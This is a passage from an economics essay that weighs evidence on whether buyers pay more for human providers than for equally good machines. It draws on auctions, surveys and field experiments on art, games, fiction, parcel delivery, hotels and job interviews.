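In the first study, people sat in groups of four, six or eight and wrote down the most they would pay for the shirt. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid more than that bought a shirt at that price. Since a bid could not change the price, participants had no reason to bid less than the shirt was worth to them. In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar some people from bidding: one in a group of four, two in a group of six or three in a group of eight. The remaining bidders offered more for the shirt than people in groups where everyone could bid.

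The auctions help to rule out the explanation that exclusion made the shirts seem rare or good, because there was always exactly one shirt for sale. Imas and Madarász also used the bids to simulate a seller's expected revenue. In a group of four, barring one person at random raised it from $1.70 to $4.04, even though there was one fewer bidder.

In other auctions, the researchers barred the people who had said they wanted the shirt least. The model predicts no boost from this, because the remaining bidders know that nobody excluded wants the shirt more than they do. Expected revenue did stay close to its level without exclusion. However, the difference in bids between the two kinds of exclusion was statistically significant only in groups of six.

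The third study is more convincing on this point. The researchers told some bidders that three other people wanted the print at least as much as they did, told others that the three wanted it no more than they did, and told the rest nothing about how much the three wanted it. Bids rose with the number of people who might miss out, except among bidders told that the others wanted the print no more than they did. Among those told that the others wanted it at least as much, 51 percent offered more as more people risked missing out, 29 percent did not change their bids and 20 percent offered less. So the motive is common but far from universal, and some people seem to dislike seeing others left out.

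Imas later wrote in *What will be scarce?* that willingness to pay "roughly doubled" when others were excluded. The median did roughly double in the first study, but the average in that study and the median in the fourth study each rose by nearly half.

A larger problem is that nobody in these experiments bought a service, and the effect did not depend on a human maker. An hour with a tutor excludes other pupils, whereas software can teach everyone at once. But a company can also ration software, as Google did when it limited invitations to Gmail. Exclusivity can also raise prices without creating much work. The clothing brand Supreme, for example, sells fairly standard clothes in small quantities at very high prices.

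Newer experiments by Imas and Graelin Mandel connect exclusivity to human work more directly. People bid for art prints that differed in how much AI was said to have contributed and in whether there was one copy or many. They valued human-made art 44 percent more when it was the only copy, but AI-generated art only 21 percent more. Imas thinks people see anything made by AI as reproducible, however few copies exist.

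These percentages measure the value of exclusivity, not the human premium. Suppose a human-made print and an AI-made print were each worth $100 as one of many copies. As the only copy, the human-made print would be worth $144 and the AI-made print $121, so exclusivity would add $23 to the human premium. AI-generated art also gained value from being exclusive, so a human maker seems to strengthen the effect without being essential to it. Imas gives no sample size or margin of error, so the precision of these figures is hard to judge.

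### Feeling superior to the provider

Customers are less keen on robots in luxury settings than in ordinary ones, according to Li and colleagues' summary of *Understanding and Mitigating the Robot Disadvantage in Luxury Services*, by Ma, Ge and colleagues. They attribute this to customers' wish to feel superior to the provider, which a robot cannot satisfy. This makes sense because a robot would defer to anyone, so its deference is no sign of the customer's rank.

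The comparison with ordinary settings is useful because customers who simply found people warmer than robots should prefer people in a cheap café too. But a weaker preference for robots does not show how much more customers would pay for a person, or whether they would go elsewhere if a hotel replaced its staff.

Luxury customers may also want to feel different from other customers. *AI (vs. Human) Recommendation on Luxury Services* reports four studies in which AI recommendations weakened this feeling. Customers were less willing to accept these recommendations when the uniqueness of the luxury was emphasised. Wanting to feel different seems closer to wanting exclusivity than to wanting someone to look down on.

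People do not always want a human provider when they buy something expensive. In the Chinese delivery data, customers were more likely to choose the robot over a human courier as the value of the parcel rose. Li and colleagues had expected that the opposite might happen, partly because of the research on luxury services. Customers probably cared more about whether the parcel would arrive safely than about who brought it. Staff in a luxury shop can also make a customer feel inferior, which gives people who fear being judged a reason to prefer a machine.

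### Borrowing a provider's prestige

A patient who boasts about a famous surgeon gains status because the surgeon ranks highly and agreed to treat them, not because the patient feels superior to the surgeon. *Someday we will all be artists* makes a related argument about performers. Imas doubts that anyone would pay $6,500 to see an AI-made album performed live, even if it were as good as Taylor Swift's *Midnights*. Fans want to see Swift in particular, and no machine shares her history.

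This is plausible for singers, but it is argued rather than tested. It is harder to apply to surgeons and tutors, because people also expect renowned ones to get better results. A high fee could therefore reflect skill, prestige or both. To separate them, researchers would have to test whether patients would still pay extra for a famous surgeon if they knew a machine operated just as well. If everyone knew the machine was better, choosing the surgeon might look foolish.

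Prestige of this kind can protect only a few jobs, since most tutors are not famous. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell raises the possibility that wages will remain a noticeable share of national income only because of a few top entertainers. Everyone else's share could become very small.

### Rank without workers

People can also gain status from things that need little or no new labour. Trammell lists natural beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets among the goods that could stay scarce however capable machines become. Imas accepts that land, energy and computing power may absorb a lot of income too.

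This is a serious problem for the "all you can want machine". Alfano and Maffettone's argument depends on people caring about where things come from, because otherwise a perfect copy of a handmade chair would be as impressive as the original. But if people care about origins, an original Van Gogh will still impress them when everyone has a perfect copy, and nobody has to work to supply it. So will a genuine Prada shoe, as long as people can tell that Prada made it. Human time would then be only one of many scarce things for the rich to compete over.

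Trammell's more original objection is that the rich can compete for status by investing. Someone who wants to impress can pay for a useless entourage, but can also buy a newspaper, a racehorse or a rocket company. In the purest case, they try to be richer than everyone else. Trammell expects wealth to become concentrated among people who compete this way, because they spend less of it.

Suppose two people each have $100 million and earn 5 percent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 4 percent of their wealth each year on servants, so it grows at only 1 percent. After 50 years, the investor has about $1.15 billion and the employer about $164 million. The employer's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about an eighth. Forethought suggests that two people competing over their investments could in principle drive the labour share towards zero, once machines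 can build more machines without human help.

However, the person with servants in this example still spends more on them than before. Trammell's argument is about labour's share of income and does not show that the servants would lose their jobs. Some prestigious investments also employ people for their human qualities. The owner of a football club, for example, needs footballers. The richest person in the world may also get plenty of status from that rank alone, but the 40,000th richest would find it harder to show off their rank without spending something.

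### Would these jobs amount to servitude?

Aristotle wrote that if shuttles could weave by themselves, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves". *The Wonderful Machines*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes this remark in a discussion of automation. Aristotle assumed that masters wanted slaves for their labour. If Veblen was right about footmen, some masters would want servants even if machines did all the work.

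Alfano and Maffettone are fairly optimistic about what such jobs would be like. If everyone had the machine, it would act like a generous welfare state. Nobody would need a job to live, so workers could turn down bad ones. They also think workers could find purpose in satisfying other people's desire for status, since many workers in rich countries already supply things that nobody strictly needs.

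This reply depends on everyone having the machine. During the transition, its owners could live in abundance while other people still needed wages and might have to accept whatever work the owners offered. In *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns start from the principle that the benefits and burdens of work should reflect people's standing as moral equals. A musician whose audience admires her can easily meet that standard, but it is much harder for a servant whose customer is paying to feel superior.

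Better pay would help the servant, but the customer would still be buying human deference. If people could afford to refuse such jobs, customers would have to pay more for that deference, and some would probably settle for a robot.

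## How large must the preference for a person be to save a job?

Some customers who want a person will accept a machine if the person costs much more. A preference for people therefore protects a job only if buyers will pay enough extra for a person. The amount needed depends on the two prices and on how good the machine is.

### The break-even condition

A buyer keeps the human provider if

h ≥ (P − M) + q

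where h is the buyer's human premium, P is the price of the person, M is the price of the machine, and q is what the machine's better quality is worth to that buyer. The premium assumes equal output, so any difference in quality has to enter separately. If the machine is worse than the person, q is negative.

Suppose a human service costs $40, an equally good machine costs $10, and the premium buyers would pay for a person is spread evenly from $0 to $50. The 40 percent of buyers whose premium is at least $30 will keep the person. If the machine then improves by an amount worth $10 to every buyer, the premium must be at least $40, and only 20 percent will keep the person.

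| Case | Premium needed | Buyers who keep the person |
|---|---|---|
| Person $40, machine $10, equal quality | $30 | 40% |
| Machine better by $10 | $40 | 20% |
| Machine better by $20 | $50 | 0% |
| Machine worse by $10 | $20 | 60% |
| Person cuts the price to $30 | $20 | 60% |
| Machine becomes free | $40 | 20% |

Almost every buyer in this example prefers a person, and the average premium is $25, but 60 percent choose the machine at the starting prices. Researchers who surveyed these buyers about their preference without mentioning prices would find almost unanimous support for an occupation that was about to lose most of its customers.

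The example also favors human providers because it includes no customers who would pay to avoid them. Some customers probably would, judging by Li and colleagues' study of embarrassing parcels. If premiums ranged from −$10 to $50, a third of buyers would keep the person at the starting prices.

A machine can attract customers by getting cheaper or better, but only the gain from getting cheaper has an obvious limit. In the example, the machine's price can fall by at most $10, while its quality could keep improving. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, point out that the cost of doing a job by machine caps the wage of a person who does the same job. A human premium raises that cap and a better machine lowers it, so the most a person can charge a given buyer is M + h − q. For a buyer with a premium of $25, this is $35 if the machine is only as good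 as the person. If the machine is better by $40, the figure is −$5, and the buyer would turn down the person's service even if it were free.

Trammell expects this to happen with taxis. He argues in Forethought's essay that rich people who prefer Waymo's driverless cars would not take an Uber even for free, just as most people would not go back to a slow, bumpy horse. More generally, he says a human service often takes up the buyer's time, which becomes more valuable as machines offer better ways to spend it. In his model, time spent on a human service is worth 1 per unit, and the same time spent on machine-made experiences is worth N(1 − e^(−K)), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and N is their quality. Once the second value exceeds 1, the buyer spends no time on the human service.

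This seems more relevant to a concert or a guided hike than to tax forms, which take little of the family's time no matter who fills them in. The model also leaves out the possibility that machines improve the human service itself. Trammell agrees that modern sound equipment has made concerts more fun, but he doubts that such improvements would usually favour people over robots.

### When buyers want only a few minutes with a person

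The break-even condition determines how many buyers keep a human provider, but not how many people have jobs. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a 2026 podcast interview, Imas describes a doctor whose job includes filling in insurance documents, calling drug companies and talking to patients. Suppose machines take over everything except delivering the diagnosis and offering support. If patients would pay more for a doctor to do that part, Imas would still count the job as relational. But a doctor who does only that part can see many more patients in a day.

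Suppose 100 workers each provide six one-hour services a day, for 600 buyers in total. Prices and premiums are the same as in the starting case. If buyers must choose between a machine and a full hour with a person, 240 of them choose the person, which is enough work for 40 workers.

Now suppose the whole premium comes from ten minutes of conversation. The firm can offer a mixed service, with ten minutes of a person's time for about $6.67 and the machine for $10. Buyers no longer have a reason to pay $40 for the full hour, and the 87 percent with a premium of at least $6.67, or 520 a day, choose the mixed service over the machine alone. But each worker can now see 36 buyers a day, so the firm needs only about 14 workers.

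| What the firm offers | Buyers a day who see a person | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Person only | 600 | 100 |
| Full hour with a person, or machine only | 240 | 40 |
| Ten minutes with a person plus the machine, or machine only | 520 | about 14 |

Compared with the choice between a full hour and a machine, the mixed service more than doubles the number of buyers who see a person but cuts the number of workers by almost two-thirds. The preference for people is as strong as before, but it costs much less to satisfy. Lower prices could bring in new buyers, but to keep all 100 workers busy, the firm would need 3,600 buyers a day for the mixed service, six times as many as it started with. With a price cut of 58 percent, that would take a price elasticity of about 2.

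Korinek and Juelfs describe an extreme case, an economy that runs entirely on machines but needs a worker to press the on-switch every morning. Human labour is essential, but extra workers would add so little that the going wage would be too low to live on.

Buyers will not always accept just a few minutes with a person. A frightened patient may want someone to stay all night, and a shorter visit would lose most of its value. Any use of a machine might also spoil the product for some buyers. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) cites auctions by Mandel and Imas in which even slight AI involvement sharply reduced what people would pay for art. If customers felt the same way about services, the firm would have to keep offering the full hour with a person. Such an objection seems more likely for a painting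 than for a medical appointment, because few patients care whether the doctor fills in the insurance documents personally.

McGurk and Khachaturov propose a test for mixed work of this kind, which they call constitutive human presence. Human labour keeps its premium if the person's judgement, attention or responsibility is part of what the buyer is paying for, but not if the person is incidental to the result. Ten minutes with the doctor could easily pass this test. McGurk and Khachaturov also accept that buyers might pay a large premium on each purchase while the market as a whole supported few livelihoods.

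### Can the task-based model include the preference?

Defenders of the task-based model can account for the preference for people by adding "done by a human" to a task's requirements. For example, "explain the diagnosis" becomes "have a person explain the diagnosis", which no machine can do at any price.

Korinek and Juelfs use a similar idea, which they call nostalgic jobs. These are jobs for which people are wanted simply because they are human, even if machines could do the work better and more cheaply. Priests, judges and lawmakers are their examples. They argue that such jobs will last only if three things are true:

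- People can tell the difference. Korinek and Juelfs imagine a robot priest that is deliberately a little imperfect so that nobody notices it is a robot.
- People still prefer a human when the machine's record is as good or better. This might not hold for judges if artificial ones turned out to be more accurate and more humane.
- People have enough income, from work or from capital, to buy each other's services.

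If people keep preferring human priests, the break-even condition is met for that job. Judges are different because judgments aren't sold, so a defendant cannot pay $30 extra for a human judge. Lawmakers decide who judges, so the job depends on what voters will accept. Trammell told Patel that he regards the reliance on human judges, jurors and legislators as transitional, because political systems have changed many times and much more efficient AI-run ones would probably outcompete the rest. That is a guess about the very long run, and it assumes that efficiency decides which political systems survive.

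Adding a human requirement to a task is also too crude for most markets, because it applies either to every buyer or to none. In the starting case, 40 percent of buyers insist on a person at those prices and the rest do not. A better model would treat the human service and the machine service as two products and let buyers choose between them. Economists routinely do this with other products, and Trammell already models human-intrinsic goods separately from what machines make. The task-based model can therefore be adapted to meet the critique. The critique is much more damaging to forecasts that use only a list of tasks, because the list contains no information about what buyers would choose.

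Defenders of task-based forecasts could reply that O\*NET already covers dealing with people. Its *Browse by Work Activities* includes "Assisting and Caring for Others" and "Establishing and Maintaining Interpersonal Relationships". The scores from Frey and Osborne and from Eloundou and colleagues also take some account of such work.

But these entries describe what workers do, and critics object that identity and status depend on what buyers want. O\*NET has a single activity for performing for people or dealing directly with the public, which includes serving customers in shops and receiving guests. It therefore groups a concert by a human pianist, which needs a human by definition, with selling groceries, which a shop can do without one. Similarly, a famous violin teacher and an unknown one do the same things in a lesson, so their task lists cannot show that some parents are paying for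 the famous teacher's name.

O\*NET also asks workers how much contact with other people their job requires, whether face to face, by telephone or otherwise. The average across 894 occupations is 4.33 out of 5, according to Singulariki's web page *Contact With Others*. Since most jobs score highly, the measure does little to identify those in which customers would pay extra for a person.

Imas complained to Patel that O\*NET is rarely updated and of very low quality, and that many economic models take demand almost as given without examining what people want. Updating O\*NET more often would help with the first problem, but addressing the second would also require asking customers.

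### The danger of circularity

EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay by the economist Adam Ozimek, argues that many jobs that machines could do have survived because customers value human contact. His examples include cashiers and travel agents, who are still at work despite self-checkout and online booking.

Some cashiers and travel agents may keep their jobs for reasons other than a preference for a person. Shops may keep cashiers because self-checkout makes theft easier. Garicano, in Silicon Continent, argues that some travel agents survived because of how the job is structured. Online booking took over tasks that were easy to separate from the rest, such as issuing tickets, and employment fell by more than 60 percent from its peak during the dot-com boom. The remaining agents moved into planning more expensive trips. Their customers may use them because they enjoy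 talking to a person or just because they want a better holiday.

If the only evidence that a job is relational is that it has survived, the claim that relational jobs survive cannot be wrong. Jobs that disappeared need not count against it either. Ozimek says cheaper or better machines can outweigh the human touch, as they did for the musicians who accompanied silent films. Imas argues that artisans declined because most households were still too poor to pay extra for handmade goods. Both explanations are plausible and consistent with the break-even condition, but neither includes a measurement of the premium from before the change, so the same theory could have explained the opposite outcome.

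Counting jobs by sector has the same weakness. Imas notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. This figure includes everyone in those sectors, and it is unclear how many of them have customers who would pay more for a person than for an equally good machine. Imas told Patel that no data yet exist to sort relational jobs from the rest, and that his account fails unless replacing the human reduces the product's value enough, in enough jobs.

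People who favour other explanations can make the same mistake. A task-based forecaster can always say that a surviving job must contain some task that machines can't do yet, and someone who believes in strong bundles can say that the job's tasks must be hard to separate.

### What to measure before the machine arrives

Imas proposes measuring what people would pay for a service done entirely by machine, and for the same service with one task left to a person. He suggests conjoint analysis, in which people choose between versions of a product with different features and prices, and researchers infer from their choices how much they value each feature. For the estate adviser, one version might include a meeting with a person and another might use software throughout. Researchers could vary the length of the meeting to test whether ten minutes is enough.

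Researchers also need to separate the premium from quality. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, did this with computer games, some designed by AI alone and others by people working with AI. Some buyers did not know who had designed each game, so any difference in what they would pay reflected quality. Other buyers did know, and the human premium is how much this information changed the difference. Buyers would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games without the information and 6.0 cents more with it, so the implied premium was less than a cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Conlon and Schwardmann note that a preference for human-made products would have to outweigh the AI's advantage in quality to keep people involved, which is the break-even condition without prices.

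This method suits products when researchers can hide who or what made them. It would be much harder to use for bedside nursing, because patients can see who is caring for them.

Surveys of attitudes are cheaper, but they don't measure how much more people would pay for a person. Someone can object to replacing therapists and still choose a chatbot over a therapist who costs $100 more. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked Americans about automation in 940 occupations. They wanted to separate objections that fade as the technology improves from objections of principle, according to the abstract quoted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that the 2,357 respondents accepted automation of about 30 percent of the occupations with today's AI,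 and 58 percent if AI became better and cheaper than a person. Much of the resistance was therefore about price and performance. The other 42 percent of occupations are good places to look for a lasting preference, and Friis and Riley identified them before knowing which jobs would survive.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked what people would pay for an AI service and found a similar gap between attitudes and amounts. Among about 2,400 responses, people who trusted AI more or liked automation more were more likely to be willing to pay something, but among those who would pay, neither attitude reliably predicted how much. If the same is true of the preference for people, a survey of attitudes could identify buyers who would pay extra for a person without showing whether they would pay $5 or $30 more.

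Measuring the premium in advance lets researchers make a forecast that could be proved wrong. In the starting case, they would predict that 40 percent of buyers will keep a person once they can easily get an equally good $10 machine. If 80 percent did so, the measured premium could explain only half of them, and researchers would have to look for another cause, such as a licensing rule or customers who did not yet trust the machine.

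## Do people choose and pay for a human when a machine does as well?

Researchers have tried to measure the human premium by asking people what they would pay, by having them choose in imagined situations, and by letting them spend real money. The premium tends to be largest in surveys and smallest when people spend real money, so a figure means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

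### Handmade gifts and symbolic purchases

Marketing researchers found a premium for human work well before generative AI. In 2015 Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer described a "handmade effect", in which people find a product more attractive if they think someone made it by hand. According to *Consumers value handmade products* (2015), their publisher's summary of the research, people who imagined buying gifts would pay up to 17 percent more for a handmade version. They didn't need to know who the maker was.

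The three researchers proposed that people feel a handmade product contains its maker's love. They tested other explanations, including effort, quality, uniqueness and authenticity, and still found that love accounted for an important part of the effect. People preferred handmade products when buying for someone they loved, but not when buying for a more distant acquaintance. They would also pay more for a handmade gift if they wanted to convey love than if they wanted the product that worked best. This might sustain demand for handmade gifts such as pottery, but it is no reason to expect people to pay more for a tax return completed by hand.

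In a follow-up described in Queensland University of Technology's *Made with Love*, people said they would pay more for a mug labelled as handmade, unless they were "doers", people who like to get on with things. Doers felt more love for a mug with no label.

*Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2021) reports six studies comparing human and robotic labour. People preferred human labour more strongly for products with symbolic value, meaning products people use to express their beliefs or personality. Granulo and colleagues attribute this to a wish to be unique, because people associate human work with unique products. On this account, someone might insist on a wedding ring made by a person but be happy with a saucepan made by a robot.

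Generative AI could weaken this motive because it can produce a different design for every customer, but it may not have done so yet. In Imas and Mandel's art auctions, being the only copy added much less value to an AI-made print than to a human-made one.

More recent surveys suggest that many people prefer human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work. But they didn't have to spend any money to say so, and the answer sounds generous to artists.

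### Readers who prefer human writing but won't pay for it

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether such opinions affect spending. They gave 654 Americans a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written it in the style of Jason Brown, an acclaimed American author. Half the participants learned that ChatGPT was the author, and the other half believed it was Brown.

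The story broke off in the middle. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend typing out text, to read the ending. A random draw set the price, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

Participants who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower overall, with some of the largest differences in authenticity and literary merit. But both groups offered an average of about 18 cents for the ending, with a difference of only 0.2 cents. They were also willing to type for about the same length of time.

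About 37 percent of participants said they would pay more for human writing. In this group, knowing that AI was involved lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but had almost no effect on how much they offered to pay. Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) quotes the two researchers as writing that many people "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are".

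The experiment is good evidence that people who give a story a low rating won't necessarily offer a low price for it. It is weaker evidence about which books people would buy, because someone halfway through a story may want to know how it ends regardless of who wrote it. Participants also made their offers in private, and Abel and Johnson point out that some people might pay extra for human writing to be seen supporting it.

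### A market in which people compete with an AI

Conlon and Schwardmann let people compete with an AI for customers. They ran three studies with a total of 1,025 Americans between July and September 2026, and registered their plans before collecting the data.

In the first study, 296 people each designed three computer games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and improved it by sending three messages to an AI coding agent, which rewrote the game each time. They could try out the result before sending the next message.

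The human designers competed against an AI that had no human help. It received a single instruction to make the basic game more creative, engaging and fun, and its one reply went to the same coding agent. It could not try out the game or revise its idea, so the designers had an advantage.

The participants then acted as customers and stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a new game for at least a minute instead of the basic version. A random price again gave them a reason to answer honestly, and human designers earned whatever their customers were willing to pay. On average, customers would pay $0.47 for an AI-designed game and $0.37 for a human-designed one.

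Professionals did not do much better. The second study recruited 180 professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators, and the third had 549 new customers value games by professionals, amateurs and the AI. Customers would still pay 0.16 standard deviations more for the AI's games than for the professionals'. They also rated the AI's games as more creative, more fun and more polished. Conlon and Schwardmann found no small group of brilliant human designers who beat everything the AI made.

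Telling customers who had designed each game barely changed the AI's advantage, which was 6.8 cents without the information and 6.0 cents with it. In the third study, some customers were also told that the human designer would receive the money they offered, and this had no detectable effect either. Customers had noticed the information, since they correctly remembered the designer of 93 percent of the games.

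The true premium for a human designer could still have been as high as about 7 cents, because the published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 6 cents either way. The experiment could easily have missed a premium of 17 percent, the most that people would pay for handmade gifts, which comes to about 6 cents on a $0.37 game. The evidence is much clearer that any premium was too small to put the human designers ahead, because customers who knew who had designed each game still offered more for the AI's.

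The designers did not predict this. Before they saw the AI's work, the amateurs expected their games to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and the professionals expected 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before they played its game. People who do a job may therefore be poor at predicting whether customers would miss them if a machine did it instead.

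### What a one-minute game leaves out

The human designers in this market also used a coding agent, so every game was partly made by AI. The experiment therefore tested whether customers would pay for a person's ideas when a machine did the rest. In Mandel and Imas's auctions, even slight AI involvement sharply reduced what people would pay for art. If customers felt the same way about games, using the coding agent had already removed most of the premium for human-designed games.

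The designers were also strangers who had finished their work before the customer arrived, whereas a nurse who keeps a patient company has to be there. Even if the experiment found that customers don't care who designed a game, that would not be evidence about whether patients care who sits with them.

Teaching takes much longer than a minute, so a fair test would have to last long enough for a pupil to get to know her teacher, and then measure both what she had learned and what her parents would pay. Researchers could not run the same experiment on a piano recital, because the audience can see whether a person is playing.

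Nobody else saw which games the customers chose, so they could not gain status by choosing a human designer. They also had little opportunity to become loyal to one. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that customers might pay more if they came to know individual designers, and there is some evidence for this from other products. Fuchs, Kaiser and colleagues (2022), in *The value of making producers personal*, found that firms can benefit from telling customers about the people who make their products.

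However, some features of the experiment should have helped the human designers. For example, customers in the first study had just designed games themselves, so they knew the effort involved and might have sympathised with other designers. Conlon and Schwardmann think their results apply to the kind of creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets with stars, such as music and books. This seems right. Somebody who illustrates greeting cards for anonymous customers should worry about these results more than a nurse or a concert pianist.

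### Hotels, parcels and job interviews

Outside the laboratory, researchers have more realistic customers but less control over what differs between the person and the machine.

In *Human Versus Robot*, Schmidt, Koerten and colleagues (2025) studied 200 hotel guests who wanted information and could get it from either a person or a robot. They found no difference in guests' satisfaction, how hospitable guests found the hotel or whether they intended to return. The experiment took place in two student-run hotels and a five-star hotel in Amsterdam, according to Hotelschool The Hague's *Human vs. Robot*.

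Guests who disliked robots could choose to talk to the person instead, so the result shows that people who are willing to use a robot are about as happy as people who prefer not to. It does not show what would happen if the hotel removed its staff. Schmidt and colleagues also point out that they tested only one part of a hotel stay. Guests probably care least about who answers when they are asking what time breakfast starts.

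Li and colleagues' data on Chinese parcel deliveries are more useful for measuring a premium, because customers paid for delivery and four stations changed one of their fees during the study. The campuses handled almost 7.5 million parcels, but customers paid for delivery of only about 3 percent and collected the rest themselves, so in most cases they wanted neither a courier nor a robot at the going price.

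| Change in fee | Change in the robot's share of deliveries |
|---|---|
| Human courier, from 2 yuan to 1 yuan | −27 percentage points |
| Human courier, from 1 yuan to free | −20 points |
| Robot, from 1.5 yuan to 2.5 yuan | −15 points |
| Robot, from 2.2 yuan to 2.8 yuan | −1 point |

At the station with the largest change, more than a quarter of deliveries moved from robots to people when the courier became 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) cheaper. Those customers valued the robot's advantages at less than 14 cents. Each estimate comes from a single station, so something else happening on that campus could have affected it. Still, many customers seem close to indifferent, and a small difference in price decides who gets the work. This could help human couriers if their wages stayed low, but it would leave them with little protection once robots became cheaper.

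Job interviews involve much more contact, and the person being interviewed has more at stake. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, a voice AI that identified itself as an AI, or a choice between the two. A human recruiter then read or listened to each interview and decided whether to offer the job.

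Among applicants who made a choice, 78 percent chose the AI. Their views about AI made little difference: 77 percent of those who expected AI to affect them well at work chose it, as did 65 percent of those who expected it to affect them badly.

Other results also suggest that most applicants did not mind the AI much. They rated its interviews as less natural, but they were about as likely to recommend the firm and to accept a job. Only 5 percent of those assigned to the AI ended the interview because they did not want to talk to it. Its interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, although the firm's recruiters had predicted it would do worse. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the experiment, but he and Henkel had registered their plans in advance.

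Convenience may have led some of the 78 percent of applicants who chose the AI to do so, so the figure doesn't show that they preferred machines as such. Applicants could talk to the AI at any time, including right after the invitation, but had to wait for a human interview. Among applicants who came in person, 69 percent chose the AI, compared with 82 percent of remote applicants, as one would expect if convenience mattered. Applicants may also have been trying to improve their chances. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model in which applicants choose whichever interviewer they expect to make them look stronger. In the experiment, those who chose the AI scored lower on language and analytical tests.

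An American experiment found that removing the interviewer can put job applicants off. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real technology jobs and varied the next step for applicants. When applicants only had to confirm their interest, 85 percent did so. Of those invited to a live online interview with a person, 68 percent took part. Only 40 percent of those asked to record answers to set questions, without an interviewer, completed the interview.

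But applicants cared much less about who would judge the recording. Those who knew that an AI would assess them were 3 percentage points less likely to finish than those who expected a human, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, Avery and colleagues found that people thought recorded interviews were less fair and meant more competition. Applicants may have wanted the employer to show it was serious about them by giving them a recruiter's time.

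These results seem to conflict with what people say about AI in hiring. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply for a job if AI helped decide who got it. Few people seem to act on this reluctance once they have applied and want the job. Applicants may still object if they are rejected. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes two studies in which applicants reacted better to an employer if a human manager reviewed an AI's decision to reject them.

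### Which work do people want to keep human?

In the largest survey on this question, by Simon Friis and James Riley, respondents accepted much more automation if AI became better and cheaper than people. Allwork.Space (2026) reports that resistance was strongest for jobs that involve trust, care and meaning. Between 94 and 96 percent approved of AI that helps people do their work, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business.

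*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* reports 23,570 ratings for 940 occupations, or about 25 for each. This is enough to compare broad groups of jobs, but not to say with much confidence that people care more about keeping one job human than another.

A more serious problem is that respondents were answering as members of the public. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* explains that the survey measured public support for automation. People can support a rule that requires human childcare workers without having children, and can oppose replacing cashiers while using the self-checkout every week. Such views could protect jobs through laws and licences even if they didn't affect what people bought.

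*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI. Each considered nine of 45 tasks in their own lives that an AI agent might do for them. They were more willing to hand over travel and communication than physical health, mental health and professional matters. People who trusted the agent or expected it to save them money were more willing to delegate. Many wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person kept the final say.

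People who feared that automation would make an activity less fulfilling were less willing to delegate it, but this reflects a wish to do it themselves rather than hire somebody. Someone who refuses to let an AI write in her therapy journal, for example, would not hire a person to write in it either. Surveys about what should stay human can therefore exaggerate the demand for human workers, because some of the activities people most want to protect are ones they would never pay anyone to do.

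### Why the results differ

People seem to care more about having a human provider when the human element is part of what they want. The amount of contact with the provider explains less than one might expect. Job applicants talk to their interviewer for much longer than a student talks to a courier, yet most of them chose the AI. An interview is a means to a job, so an applicant who gets the job has lost little by talking to a machine. But people want a sympathetic message after bad news for its own sake. When Wenger and colleagues let people choose between messages from a human and an AI, participants chose the human somewhat more often, even though they rated the AI's messages higher.

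The type of product matters for a similar reason. A gift or a painting can express something about its maker, giver or owner, while a parcel delivery or a game that a stranger plays for a minute expresses very little. This may be why human makers earned a premium in the art auctions but not in the game market. The difference could also have other causes, since the experiments used different products, participants and degrees of AI involvement.

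Hotel guests, job applicants and the people in Wenger and colleagues' experiments could choose a person or a machine for free, so their choices show which they preferred but not how much they would have paid for it. The handmade studies do give an amount, but it is modest. A 17 percent premium on a $50 machine-made gift is $8.50, so a potter whose version costs $20 more to make would lose the sale even if the customer preferred handmade pottery.

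The studies also differed in how well the machine did compared with the human. Abel and Johnson held quality fixed by giving everyone the same story, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's AI made games that customers liked more. The studies of handmade goods did not ask people to give up a better product, so it is risky to apply the premium they found to work that AI already does better.

The premium might shrink as people get used to machines, but the evidence is mixed. In the delivery data, customers who had used a robot last time were about 25 percentage points more likely than new customers to choose a robot, and those who had used a human courier were about 50 points less likely. These customers may have formed a habit, or they may have had the same preferences from the start. Abel and Johnson found no significant difference between people who followed news about AI closely and people who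 did not. None of these studies tracked the same customers long enough to tell whether a preference for people fades.

None of these studies had customers pay for nursing, lessons or a live performance from a person when an equally good machine was available, either. So the evidence for a large premium is weakest in the jobs where people most expect one. This is a reason to be uncertain about those jobs rather than to assume that they will turn out like the computer games.

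### Can buyers tell, and can they trust a label?

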